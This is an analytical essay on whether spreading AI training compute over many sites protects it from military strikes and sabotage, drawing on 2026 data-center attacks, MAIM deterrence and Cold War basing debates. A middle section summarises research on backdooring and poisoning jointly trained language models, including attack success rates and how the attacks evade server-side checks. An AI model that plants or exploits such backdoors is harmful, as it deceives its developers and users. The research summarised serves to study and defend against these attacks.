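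If the sources are right, this is a real case of a government dispersing AI compute because it fears attack, rather than because one place can't supply enough electricity. But the new sites would probably still be large. Dividing the remaining 4 gigawatts among 20 sites would put 200 megawatts at each, which is 20 times the level below which satellite images become unreliable. Iran would have more targets, all easy to find and within its range. The first gigawatt would also stay in one place.

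Dispersal can also make air defense harder. A single campus needs one set of interceptors, while 20 sites scattered around a country need either many more or a system that can cover them all. Russia had this problem in October. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that the country had too few air defenses for its size. The UAE is much smaller, so it is easier to cover but has fewer distant places to build.

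The redesign may serve purposes other than protecting training. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described Stargate UAE as a way to connect the country's government agencies and businesses to advanced models, which is serving, and the UAE also needs to reassure foreign investors. The concern also extends beyond AI. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, reports that the government is considering putting parts of two of its largest infrastructure projects, Stargate UAE and an airport, underground.

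Russia has mainly responded by trying to protect its existing sites. Some data center operators have bought anti-drone equipment, and the digital development ministry has discussed military protection for the sites. Some Russian commentators compared Yandex's outages with Sberbank's apparently normal service and concluded that the bank's data centers were better protected. But Sberbank may have had less running at Balakovo, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as still under construction.

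### What the attackers were after

The Balakovo strike is the one most likely to have been aimed at future AI development. Russian state media had reported in 2024 that the site would house the country's biggest supercomputer, which is due to start operating in 2027. Reuters wrote that the October strikes appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions. Ukraine said it was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data sites, and the Yandex strikes did so much damage to everyday life that retaliation alone could explain them. Both motives may have played a part.

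Iran's motives were clearer. CNN describes Iran's strategy as countering military strength with economic pain, and Amazon's work for the American armed forces also gave Iran a military justification. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from finishing a model. Aims like these make an attacker's job much easier, because it can choose targets by their owner, as Iran could with any large Amazon building in the Gulf, without finding out what the chips inside are doing.

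In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, the military historian Phillips O'Brien (2026) expects governments to regard data centers as effective and legitimate strategic targets from now on. Their legitimacy depends partly on the laws of war, but they were certainly effective targets for disruption. The Associated Press notes that even a drone with a relatively light explosive load can do lasting damage to a data center, and neither Amazon's wealth nor the air defenses near Yandex's sites prevented such damage.

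However, there is little sign that the attacks won concessions. Ukraine retaliated for Russia's September strikes by hitting Russian data centers, and the United States answered Iran's attacks by hitting an Iranian one. In October, Iran's security chief was still threatening data centers and undersea cables if the fighting resumed.

All these attacks took place during wars that had begun for other reasons, and none was part of a conflict between the United States and China. Iran damaged American companies' property in the Gulf, not in the United States. Ukraine hit data centers inside Russia, a nuclear-armed country, which had seemed especially dangerous, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence of how the American or Chinese government would react if the other's missiles destroyed an AI data center on its soil in peacetime, because Russia had already been fighting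 Ukraine for more than four years and had endured attacks on its refineries and warehouses.

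## Can a spread-out run be sabotaged without striking its sites?

Defenders of MAIM can reply that spreading a run across many sites protects it less than it seems to, because a rival would begin with insiders and hackers rather than missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues add that training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so a developer might mistake sabotage for bad luck. They model this kind of sabotage on Stuxnet, a cyberattack meant to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment in secret.

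The reply is partly right, because a hacker who gets into a developer's training software doesn't need to know how many buildings it runs in. But dispersal does change some of the things a saboteur could attack.

### What twenty sites share

The table compares a run on one site with the same run on 20 mid-size sites under one owner.

| Part of the run | What changes with 20 sites |
|---|---|
| Training software | Nothing: every site runs the same program, and any flaw in it |
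| Central engineering staff | Little: roughly the same people control the run |
| Synchronization system | One system now connects every site |
| Local staff | More people in total, with fewer at each site |
| Links between sites | From none to at least 20 |
| Places holding a full copy of the model | From one to 20, unless the owner uses pipelines |

Kryś and colleagues describe two kinds of centralization and say that most training networks have at least one. Algorithmic centralization means a single server merges the updates. Operational centralization means one organizing layer assigns the work and monitors the machines. The system in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* has both, because all its learners depend on the syncer and one resource manager allocates the chips.

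Even training runs open to strangers rely on shared components. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run, but Lidin and colleagues explain that participants exchanged all their updates through one company's storage service, and that a validator chose which updates to use in each round. According to *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which describes the validation scheme, a single leading validator supplies the list of accepted participants and the location of the checkpoints.

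Spreading a run over more sites gives a saboteur more chances. Suppose each site has an independent 2% chance of employing someone who works for a rival. The chance of at least one such person is 2% with one site, 33% with 20 and 98% with 200. These figures exaggerate the effect, because a site with ten racks needs far fewer people than a large campus. But a rival's agent at one of 20 sites is a problem only if that site can damage the whole run.

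### What one corrupted participant can do

Several research teams have tested this kind of sabotage on models that multiple participants train together. Most study *backdoors*, hidden flaws that make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

In *Ghost in the Cloud*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) let one hostile participant help train three widely used models that already refused harmful requests. The resulting backdoor worked 80% of the time without making the models worse at ordinary tasks. They also tested two defenses on the central server. One rejects updates that lower the model's performance, and the other sends the updated model harmful requests and checks for harmful answers. Both worked against cruder attacks but detected this one only 7% of the time. An earlier workshop version reported success above 70% and detection below 5% with a few attackers and two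 models. Synchronizing less often doesn't seem to prevent the problem, because Tang and colleagues include local SGD among the vulnerable setups.

An attacker who controls just one stage of a pipeline can sabotage the run. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) split a billion-parameter model into four stages and let the attacker control only the second, which handles neither the users' text nor the model's answers. The team then trained the model further on conversations about finance. When the backdoor's trigger was present, the share of safe answers fell from 80% to 6%, yet the model learned its financial task almost as well as it did without the attack. After additional safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of unsafe prompts.

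Reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, has a similar weakness. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) had four participants, one of them hostile, train models of 1.5 billion parameters by sharing their attempts at math and programming problems. In the most successful attack, nearly all the honest models' answers showed an unwanted behavior within about 40 rounds. An attack on programming answers succeeded a little over half the time. Another attack taught the honest models to write answers more than twice as long as necessary, which would make the models more expensive to run.

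These results are worrying for anyone who wants to trust a jointly trained model, but they are less relevant to MAIM. The models were tiny by frontier standards, and the backdoors were hard to notice because they left the models' abilities intact. A state that fears a rival's superintelligence gains little if the rival gets an equally capable model that misbehaves when triggered. The backdoor delays the project only if the owner finds it and decides to retrain.

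### Sabotage that makes the model worse

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, studied interference that stops a model from learning properly, which is closer to the kind of sabotage MAIM involves. They trained a 600-million-parameter model in a pipeline of 128 workers, a quarter of them hostile. Without a defense, the final loss rose from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 11.76, depending on the attack, and a run at the upper end of that range is ruined.

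Their defense places trusted computers between the stages, which compare each worker's output with a running average and exclude workers that deviate too far or too often. In tests with several attacks at once and 37.5% of workers hostile, it caught 87% to 92% of them, and the final loss was almost the same as in an undisturbed run. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, it caught only 69%, but the final loss was just 0.05 higher than normal.

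Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that attacks weak enough to escape detection do little harm, but this may understate what an attacker who wants to stay hidden can do. Four kinds of tampering escaped detection completely and raised the loss by about 2% to 4.5%. A frontier developer would care a great deal about a 4% difference, and might well blame its data or its settings. However, this damage came from corrupting a quarter of the workers, and a single corrupted site out of 20 would probably do less.

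Other defenses look promising within narrower limits. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) filters out hostile participants and adds only 3.2% to training time. It made models with 7 and 8 billion parameters safer when 30% of participants were hostile, but participants were training a small add-on of at most 6.8 million parameters, not the whole model. Blagoev and colleagues tested two ways to screen shared answers: checking how likely the model would have been to write them, and having another language model judge them. These stopped every attack except the one that lengthened answers, which a length limit would reduce.

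In the Covenant-72B run, the validator tested whether each participant's update reduced the model's errors, and the system scaled updates so that no unusually large one could dominate the average. The run produced a good model with open participation, which is encouraging, but it wasn't a controlled test against a capable saboteur. Tang and colleagues' backdoor passed a broadly similar performance check.

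### When one owner controls every site

All these studies assume that participants bring their own machines and cannot be fully trusted. A state project would choose its staff, own its chips and write its own software. To become a hostile participant, a rival would have to recruit someone at a site or take over its computers, which is much harder than joining an open network. Secrecy would also help, because the attack that Ersoy and colleagues tested requires knowing the starting model and exactly how the owner has divided it. Open projects publish this information, but a state project would conceal it, at least from outsiders.

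Single ownership also makes some defenses easier. An owner can supply the trusted computers that *SENTINEL* needs, and Blagoev and colleagues' first check is best suited to runs where every participant has the same model. Mid-size sites don't need pipelines between them, so one corrupted site out of 20 contributes only a twentieth of each average, although *Ghost in the Cloud* suggests that averaging alone isn't a reliable defense.

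The sites can also check each other's work. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a log that records the order of messages, failures and updates in enough detail to repeat a run bit for bit. It is meant for debugging, but a security team could use it to repeat part of one site's work at another and compare the results. This would remove some of the cover that Hendrycks and colleagues expect unpredictability to give saboteurs.

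Repeating everything would double the cost, but a sample may be enough. Suppose the owner repeats a random 5% of each site's rounds. If a site tampers with n rounds, then:

chance of catching it = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

Random checks would catch a tampering site about 40% of the time if it corrupted 10 rounds and over 99% of the time if it corrupted 100. Persistent tampering by one site is therefore hard to hide, though occasional tampering could escape detection. Dolatabadi and colleagues object that some attacks ruin a model within a few steps, before a random check would catch them. But damage that sudden would be obvious, and the owner could go back to a checkpoint.

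None of this works if all the sites have the same fault. *SENTINEL* assumes that fewer than half of the workers at any stage are hostile, which is plausible for strangers who join independently. If one owner runs every site, a flaw in their shared software could compromise them all at once, and comparing them would then show perfect agreement. An engineer with authority over that software could do much the same. To guard against this, the owner would need a second team with separate software to check the first, as it would for a run in a single building.

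### Cutting links and knocking out sites

Dispersal is more useful against attacks that only stop something from working. Low-communication methods need little bandwidth, so the owner can more easily afford a spare route to each site, and a short network failure between exchanges does not slow the run.

Asynchronous training continues when a site is lost. If the syncer failed, the learners could continue separately for a while, though their copies of the model would diverge. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, so replacing it would be far easier than replacing a hall of AI chips.

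Fault tolerance makes it easy to leave out a site that has failed, but it doesn't exclude one that keeps sending corrupted updates that look plausible, because that site isn't missing. Sabotaging the shared software could also stop all the sites at once, which random failures almost never do.

### How long would the delay last?

Digital sabotage usually leaves the chips working, so the delay depends mainly on how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose it starts on day s, the owner discovers it on day d, and the owner then needs r days to find and fix the cause. If there is a clean checkpoint from day s:

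delay = (d − s) + r

If sabotage starts on day 20 of a 100-day run, goes unnoticed until day 80 and takes two weeks to fix, the run finishes 74 days late. That is longer than the 50-day delay from destroying half the sites at the midpoint. If the owner notices after two days, the delay is 16 days, 14 of them for repairs. If the owner can't work out when the sabotage started, it may have to restart the run, which would make the delay in the first example 94 days.

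The number of sites doesn't appear in this formula and matters only indirectly, by making the sabotage easier or harder to notice. Skilled saboteurs could therefore delay a dispersed run by weeks or months, as the reply on behalf of MAIM supposes. Delaying it by years would be much harder, because the owner keeps its chips and staff and can close one way in each time it discovers sabotage. The attacker also may not know whether its sabotage is working, whereas it can confirm a strike by photographing the destroyed building.

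The need for secrecy also makes deterrence harder. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge. But a state that reveals a particular flaw in its rival's software can no longer rely on it. So states can only make general threats, and a government confident in its own security might not believe them.

### Stealing the model instead

A rival that can't stop a run might instead steal a copy of the trained model's weights (its parameters). *Superintelligence Strategy* puts such theft on the same rung of its escalation ladder as covert sabotage, but theft reduces the owner's lead without disrupting the run.

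Dispersal probably makes the model's weights easier to steal. In data-parallel training, each of 20 sites holds a full copy of the model, so the model may be only as safe as the least secure site. The owner also can't protect the weights just by limiting how much data leaves each building, because the sites must regularly send each other large updates. It can encrypt that traffic and block other destinations, but it has to do both correctly at all 20 sites.

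Pipelines have the opposite weakness. A thief at one of four equal stages gets only a quarter of the model, but a saboteur there may be able to corrupt all of it. An owner choosing between the two layouts is therefore partly choosing between theft and sabotage risks. A state in a race might reasonably worry more about theft, since retraining can repair a damaged model but can't undo a theft.

Theft only partly substitutes for destruction. A copy taken during pretraining lacks whatever the model would have learned later, including the abilities that reinforcement learning adds. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a model at scale also takes a lot of specialized hardware, so a country short of chips would get less out of it. The owner also keeps its researchers and data centers, so the thief may have to steal the next model too.

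The usefulness of theft also depends on what the thief fears. Having the same model helps a state that worries its rival will dominate it. But if the state worries that nobody can control the model, stealing it creates a second project that could go wrong. MAIM is supposed to address both dangers, while theft addresses only the first.

### What nobody has measured

Public research does not seem to have measured how long sabotage would delay a frontier run, whether on one site or 20. The experiments measure how often a backdoor works, how many hostile workers a defense catches and how much the loss rises. Converting any of these into months of delay would require knowing how quickly a well-guarded developer notices that something is wrong, and developers have good reasons to keep that secret.

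None of these studies has compared a concentrated run with a dispersed one under the same owner and the same security. A small model would be enough for this test. A developer could train it twice, once in one building and once across 20, let a trusted team try to sabotage both runs, and record how long the damage went unnoticed. Until someone does this, the claim that dispersal makes no difference to covert sabotage is plausible for attacks on shared software but little more than a guess for attacks through a single site.

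## Does spreading compute out make attacks and war less likely?

Dispersal makes a training run harder to stop with missiles. A rival that can't easily stop the run may give up on force and negotiate, prepare a larger attack, or attack sooner. Its choice depends mostly on how much it fears the finished model, and people who disagree about dispersal tend to assume different levels of fear.

### The case for dispersal

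A strike that looks easy and limited is dangerous because leaders may be tempted to order it. If a rival's project fills one campus, advisers can tell a head of government that a single night's bombing would set it back by months, and that the other side might accept this as a limited act. Even if they are right about the delay, they could badly misjudge the reaction. Spreading the project across many sites removes that option and leaves a choice between bargaining and general war. Nuclear-armed governments facing that choice have nearly always bargained. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller at RAND use similar reasoning to recommend a more resilient American AI industry.

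Dispersal also reduces each side's fear that the other will strike first. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that armed forces increasingly depend on commercial cloud computing to combine sensor data and select targets. If two rivals each keep most of that computing on a few campuses, whichever strikes first in a crisis gains a military advantage, so the crisis could lead to war even if neither side wants one. Spreading the computing out reduces that advantage and makes it safer for both sides to wait.

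A state whose training run can survive losses is also hard to coerce. In a 100-day run on 20 equal sites, losing three sites at the midpoint delays completion by about nine days, so the government can refuse an attacker's demands and take time to find out who was responsible before responding.

### The case against it

These arguments treat an attack as the main thing to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues think an unrestrained race would be worse. They expect mutual vulnerability to produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence and avoids many of the ways people could lose control of it. Without that restraint, they warn, officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control rather than fall behind. By comparison, they note, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first nuclear test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. If they are right, a developer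 that stops worrying about sabotage loses one of its best reasons to slow down, so spreading compute out could make everyone less safe even if it prevented every attack.

Nor does it prevent every attack. Let L be the harm that a rival expects if it leaves the project alone, q the chance that an attack would prevent that harm, and W the cost of the retaliation and war that would follow. An attack looks worthwhile if

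q × L > W

The numbers below are invented, on an arbitrary scale, to show how dispersal changes the comparison.

| Attack | q | W | Looks worthwhile if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited strike on one campus | 80% | 30 | 38 |
| Limited strike on a few of 20 sites | 10% | 30 | 300 |
| Wide strike on most of 20 sites | 60% | 70 | 117 |

Dispersal prevents attacks by moderately frightened rivals but makes attacks by terrified ones larger. A government that puts L at 80 would attack the campus but not the 20 sites. A government that puts L at 150 would attack in either case, and attacking 20 sites would start a much bigger war.

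A terrified rival also has reasons to attack early. Dispersal takes time, and a rival that sees it under way may strike while the chips are still in one place. Attacks on chip production also cause longer delays if they come early. Or the rival may attack ports, power grids or satellites instead of data centers, which could harm bystanders far more.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two Cold War examples of how far such fears can go. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. But the United States attacked neither country, although China's program was young and had few sites. Evidently, a state must be very afraid before it will attack a major power, even when the target is concentrated. Mazarr sees little sign that Washington or Beijing is that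 afraid of AI, so for now dispersal would probably prevent more attacks than it would make larger. That could change quickly if one government became convinced that the other was months away from superintelligence.

### Keeping compute vulnerable on purpose

MAIM depends on projects being vulnerable, so some of its defenders want states to keep them that way. Hendrycks and colleagues propose formal understandings that neither side will fortify its data centers, because they worry that even rumors of fortification could persuade a rival that someone was about to bid for dominance. They would add inspections in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They also mention joint off-switches that would let several states disable a project together.

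The reply posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article goes further, suggesting that states might centralize their compute even after they no longer need to, and disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is doing. Most of this requires both sides to agree, but the reply argues that one state could enforce some of it alone by threatening to disable any large underground data center that a rival tried to build. It adds that governments might eventually regard hardening and dispersing compute as acts of war, though it concedes that this would reverse present attitudes.

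A threat of war over underground sites is fairly credible, because a huge excavation is slow and hard to disguise. A threat of war over dispersal is harder to make credible, because a developer can rent space in ordinary buildings and may be spreading out only to find electricity.

Deliberate vulnerability also has a drawback that its supporters don't discuss. A campus left exposed to reassure one rival is exposed to everyone else too. After the 2026 attacks in the Gulf and Russia, a government would struggle to explain why it had left its most valuable computers unprotected. An agreement could allow defenses against drones and forbid those against heavier missiles, but the same interceptors may work to some extent against both.

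### The comparison with the ABM Treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues base the idea on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. Such defenses can make it more attractive to strike first, because a state that destroyed most of its enemy's missiles on the ground might hope to shoot down the few fired in return. The enemy, expecting this, would build more missiles. The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) presents limits on defenses as a way to curb the race in offensive weapons and make nuclear war less likely. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that each side could defend only its capital and one missile field, at least 1,300 kilometers apart, so that neither could build a nationwide defense.

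Protecting something can alarm a rival as much as building a weapon, so the comparison with the ABM Treaty is partly right. But the treaty preserved each side's ability to retaliate, so the vulnerability it left mattered mainly to a state considering starting a war. A state that deliberately left its compute vulnerable could be attacked in peacetime because a rival objected to its research. Defenders of MAIM would answer that the bid for dominance is the real aggression and sabotage only a response. That argument requires both sides to recognize such a bid, and a training run is much harder to interpret than a missile launch.

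The ABM Treaty also left most cities undefended while allowing some protection for missiles, whereas MAIM would leave AI compute undefended and try to keep the fighting away from cities. MAIM is the more humane arrangement if it holds.

An agreement against dispersal would be harder to verify than the ABM Treaty, though. ABM systems needed large radars and launch sites, which satellites could watch and which had no commercial use. Inspectors of dispersal would need evidence that a state had no scattered training sites, and satellites can't reliably find sites below about 10 megawatts. They would do better to count chips and check that nearly all of them were at declared campuses, allowing some elsewhere for ordinary business. Even then the agreement might not last. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and a developer with the software ready could spread a training run over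 existing data centers much faster than any country can build a missile defense.

### Harden, conceal and threaten retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe nearly the opposite policy as an option for the United States, though they don't firmly recommend it. The government would harden its AI projects against attack, make it hard for a rival to tell how advanced they were or where to strike, and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attempt at sabotage. Hardening and concealment are forms of denial, while the threat of retaliation is punishment.

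They admit that this is risky. Its attraction is that it keeps a decisive American victory possible, whereas accepting MAIM might lock in the present balance of power. They also don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM would be without close coordination on red lines and escalation. Yet they warn in the same article that an AI arms race could lead to a loss of control over AI, a third world war, or both. The reply beneath the article calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and describes it as plausible but destabilizing.

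The three parts of the policy don't fit together very well. Hardening discourages an attack only if the rival knows about it, and concealment leaves the rival to guess. A frightened government is likely to assume the worst, and may treat every unexplained building as part of the project. Wildeford and Delaney's objection to MAIM also applies to the promise of retaliation. It is hard to believe that a president would start a major war over a few wrecked server halls, and it would be alarming if a president were willing to.

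A government that mainly wants to avoid an attack would do better to publicize that its training run can survive one, while keeping the exact locations of the compute secret. The United States once planned to do much the same with nuclear missiles.

### What dispersed missiles protect

Wohlstetter (1958), a strategist at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that two countries with nuclear weapons would not automatically deter each other, contrary to what many people believed in the 1950s. Deterring an attack requires the ability to strike back after suffering one, he wrote, and even a large arsenal might not survive long enough to be used. A journalist had suggested that ten old bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were in ten separate, very strong shelters, the chance that one of them would survive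 the attack on it was about one in a million.

He considered some dispersal essential, because it forces the attacker to send a larger force, which is easier to detect and harder to coordinate. But he thought dispersal would work as the main defense only briefly, since an extra base costs the defender more than an extra weapon costs the attacker. A missile costing about $16 million could destroy a squadron of heavy bombers costing perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had an advantage of about ten to one.

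Dispersed compute also does badly on this test. Spreading the 10^26 FLOP run over 20 sites would require about $350 million to $1.3 billion in extra chips, or roughly $18 million to $70 million per additional site. A long-range cruise missile costs a few million dollars, and an attack drone much less.

The MX missile shelters, which the Carter administration chose in 1979, took dispersal much further. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) traces the search for safer ways to base missiles to the mid-1960s, when it became clear that fixed sites would eventually be vulnerable. The government planned to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. Trucks would shuffle the missiles and thousands of decoys around, so the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying every missile. OTA's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), by the Office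 of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, assumed that 85% of Soviet warheads would destroy their targets. As long as there were at least as many shelters as warheads:

surviving missiles = (shelters − 0.85 × warheads) ÷ 23

The 4,600 shelters would save 100 missiles from an attack with 2,700 warheads. OTA thought the Soviet Union could have 7,000 warheads available for the attack by 1990, in which case saving 100 missiles would take 8,250 shelters. The cost, including operation to the year 2000, would rise from about $43 billion to $62 billion in 1980 dollars. The United States would also have to choose the number of shelters years before it knew how many warheads to expect. The Reagan administration abandoned the plan in 1981.

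Neither example shows that 20 data centers could survive a determined attack by a great power, which could easily afford 20 missiles. But Wohlstetter was considering an enemy that had already decided on nuclear war, so each extra target would only have required another missile. For a state that hopes to keep its attack limited, each extra target also raises the risk of general war, and that risk provides most of the protection that dispersed compute has.

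Even if dispersal protected compute and missiles equally well, the effect on a rival would be different.

| | Dispersed missiles | Dispersed training run |
|---|---|---|
| What survives an attack | The ability to retaliate | The project the rival fears |
| What happens if nobody attacks | The missiles stay in their shelters | The owner finishes the model |
| What a rival gains by holding back | It avoids retaliation | It avoids retaliation, but still faces the model |

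A missile kept for retaliation harms only a state that attacks first, so protecting it gives a rival another reason not to attack. A training run continues even if the rival doesn't attack. Protecting it doesn't reduce the rival's fear of the finished model, and may increase that fear by making the project more likely to succeed.

Wohlstetter wrote that deterrence is "a matter of comparative risks", and that the Soviet Union might sensibly strike first if doing nothing looked worse, for example if it faced a disastrous defeat elsewhere. MAIM is based on the assumption that AI will put a state in roughly this position. If so, showing the state that a limited attack would fail may not deter it.

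The MX could be used for more than retaliation because it was accurate enough to threaten Soviet missile silos, and OTA expected the Soviet Union to worry as the number of MX missiles grew. OTA also distinguished three meanings of stability: whether either side is tempted to strike first, whether a crisis could lead to war by accident or miscalculation, and whether each side has an incentive to keep building. Dispersed compute reduces the temptation to make a limited first strike. It makes miscalculation more likely if one side can no longer tell what the other is doing, and it encourages building by removing a reason for restraint.

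The nuclear comparison works better for computers that armed forces use to run finished models. If those computers survive, a state can still defend itself and coordinate a response, so protecting them discourages an attack much as protecting missiles does. But the same chips can usually train models too. A state that spreads out its military computing for defensive reasons also gets the means to spread out a training run, and its rival can't easily tell which it intends.

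### Civilians and lawful targets

Dispersal may work against Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to build far from cities. Mid-size sites can fit into commercial buildings on the edge of a town, where power lines, fiber and technicians are already available. An owner could choose 20 remote locations instead, but would lose some of the convenience and disguise that make mid-size sites attractive.

Remoteness would protect people better with data centers than it would have with the MX missile. OTA estimated that fallout from an attack on the MX shelters in the desert could kill anywhere from under 5 million to more than 20 million people, depending on the wind. A conventional missile that hits an isolated data center endangers mainly the people in or near it. However, it may cut off services that people far away depend on, particularly if the owner uses the site for both training and commercial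 work.

The law of armed conflict can permit attacks on data centers. Under the definition that UNIDIR cites, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data center that serves both civilians and the armed forces can meet this definition, but one that trains a purely commercial chatbot probably wouldn't. A site training a model for the armed forces might qualify before the model was finished, because "purpose" covers intended future use. In peacetime, an attacker would also face the separate legal question of whether it could use force at all.

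UNIDIR adds that an attacker must judge the military advantage of striking a site without considering whether its owner has backups. It gives little explanation, but the likely reasons are that a backup elsewhere doesn't change what the site contributes, and that otherwise a state could make any military data center unlawful to attack by duplicating it.

Under this rule, the owner of a dispersed training run can't argue that a site can't lawfully be attacked because the other 19 would continue the run without it. If the run counts as a military objective, each of its sites may count as one too, so dispersal increases the number of lawful targets. The attacker would still have to avoid civilian harm that was excessive in relation to the military advantage, which would be harder at a site that also held a hospital's records.

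The defending state must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, and UNIDIR asks whether this might require it to separate military data centers from civilian ones. If so, a government that hid a military training run among ordinary customers in a city could be breaking the law. But separating them would show an attacker which buildings to hit. UNIDIR also asks whether civilian engineers could lose their protection if their work amounted to direct participation in the fighting. Using more sites could expose more engineers to that risk.

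### Who gains

The state in the lead has the most to protect. Spreading out its compute lets it keep developing AI despite threats and preserves its chance of getting far ahead. But staying ahead requires the largest training runs, which are the hardest to spread out and hide.

If compute is spread out, a state that is behind loses a way to hold the leader back, but it can protect its own work more easily because catching up takes smaller training runs. This may benefit China overall. The paper presenting the strike model describes a preemptive Chinese attack on American compute as almost infeasible, since China would have to hit many more targets with forces less able to reach them. China would therefore lose a threat it could barely carry out and gain some protection from a country much better able to attack it. However, spreading compute out makes training less efficient, which would hurt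 China more because it is short of chips.

Countries with no frontier compute have no project to protect through dispersal, but they may lose influence when other countries disperse theirs. The strike model's author suggests that a nuclear-armed country without AI infrastructure might threaten the leading countries' data centers to gain time for negotiation. A country with a small arsenal could threaten a few campuses much more believably than dozens of scattered sites.

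Some of these countries might host part of another state's compute. Wohlstetter thought an enemy would hesitate more if it had to attack several countries, but he warned that bases abroad often come with joint control, which can delay or prevent a decision. A host would gain investment and perhaps a say in how the computers were used, but it would become a target. UNIDIR warns that when armed forces rely on data centers in neutral countries, an enemy may feel compelled to strike there, which would spread the war.

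Most countries have neither the missiles to make such a threat nor data centers that a great power would want to use. They would benefit if dispersal kept the great powers from fighting but suffer if it sped up a race that ended in a loss of control.
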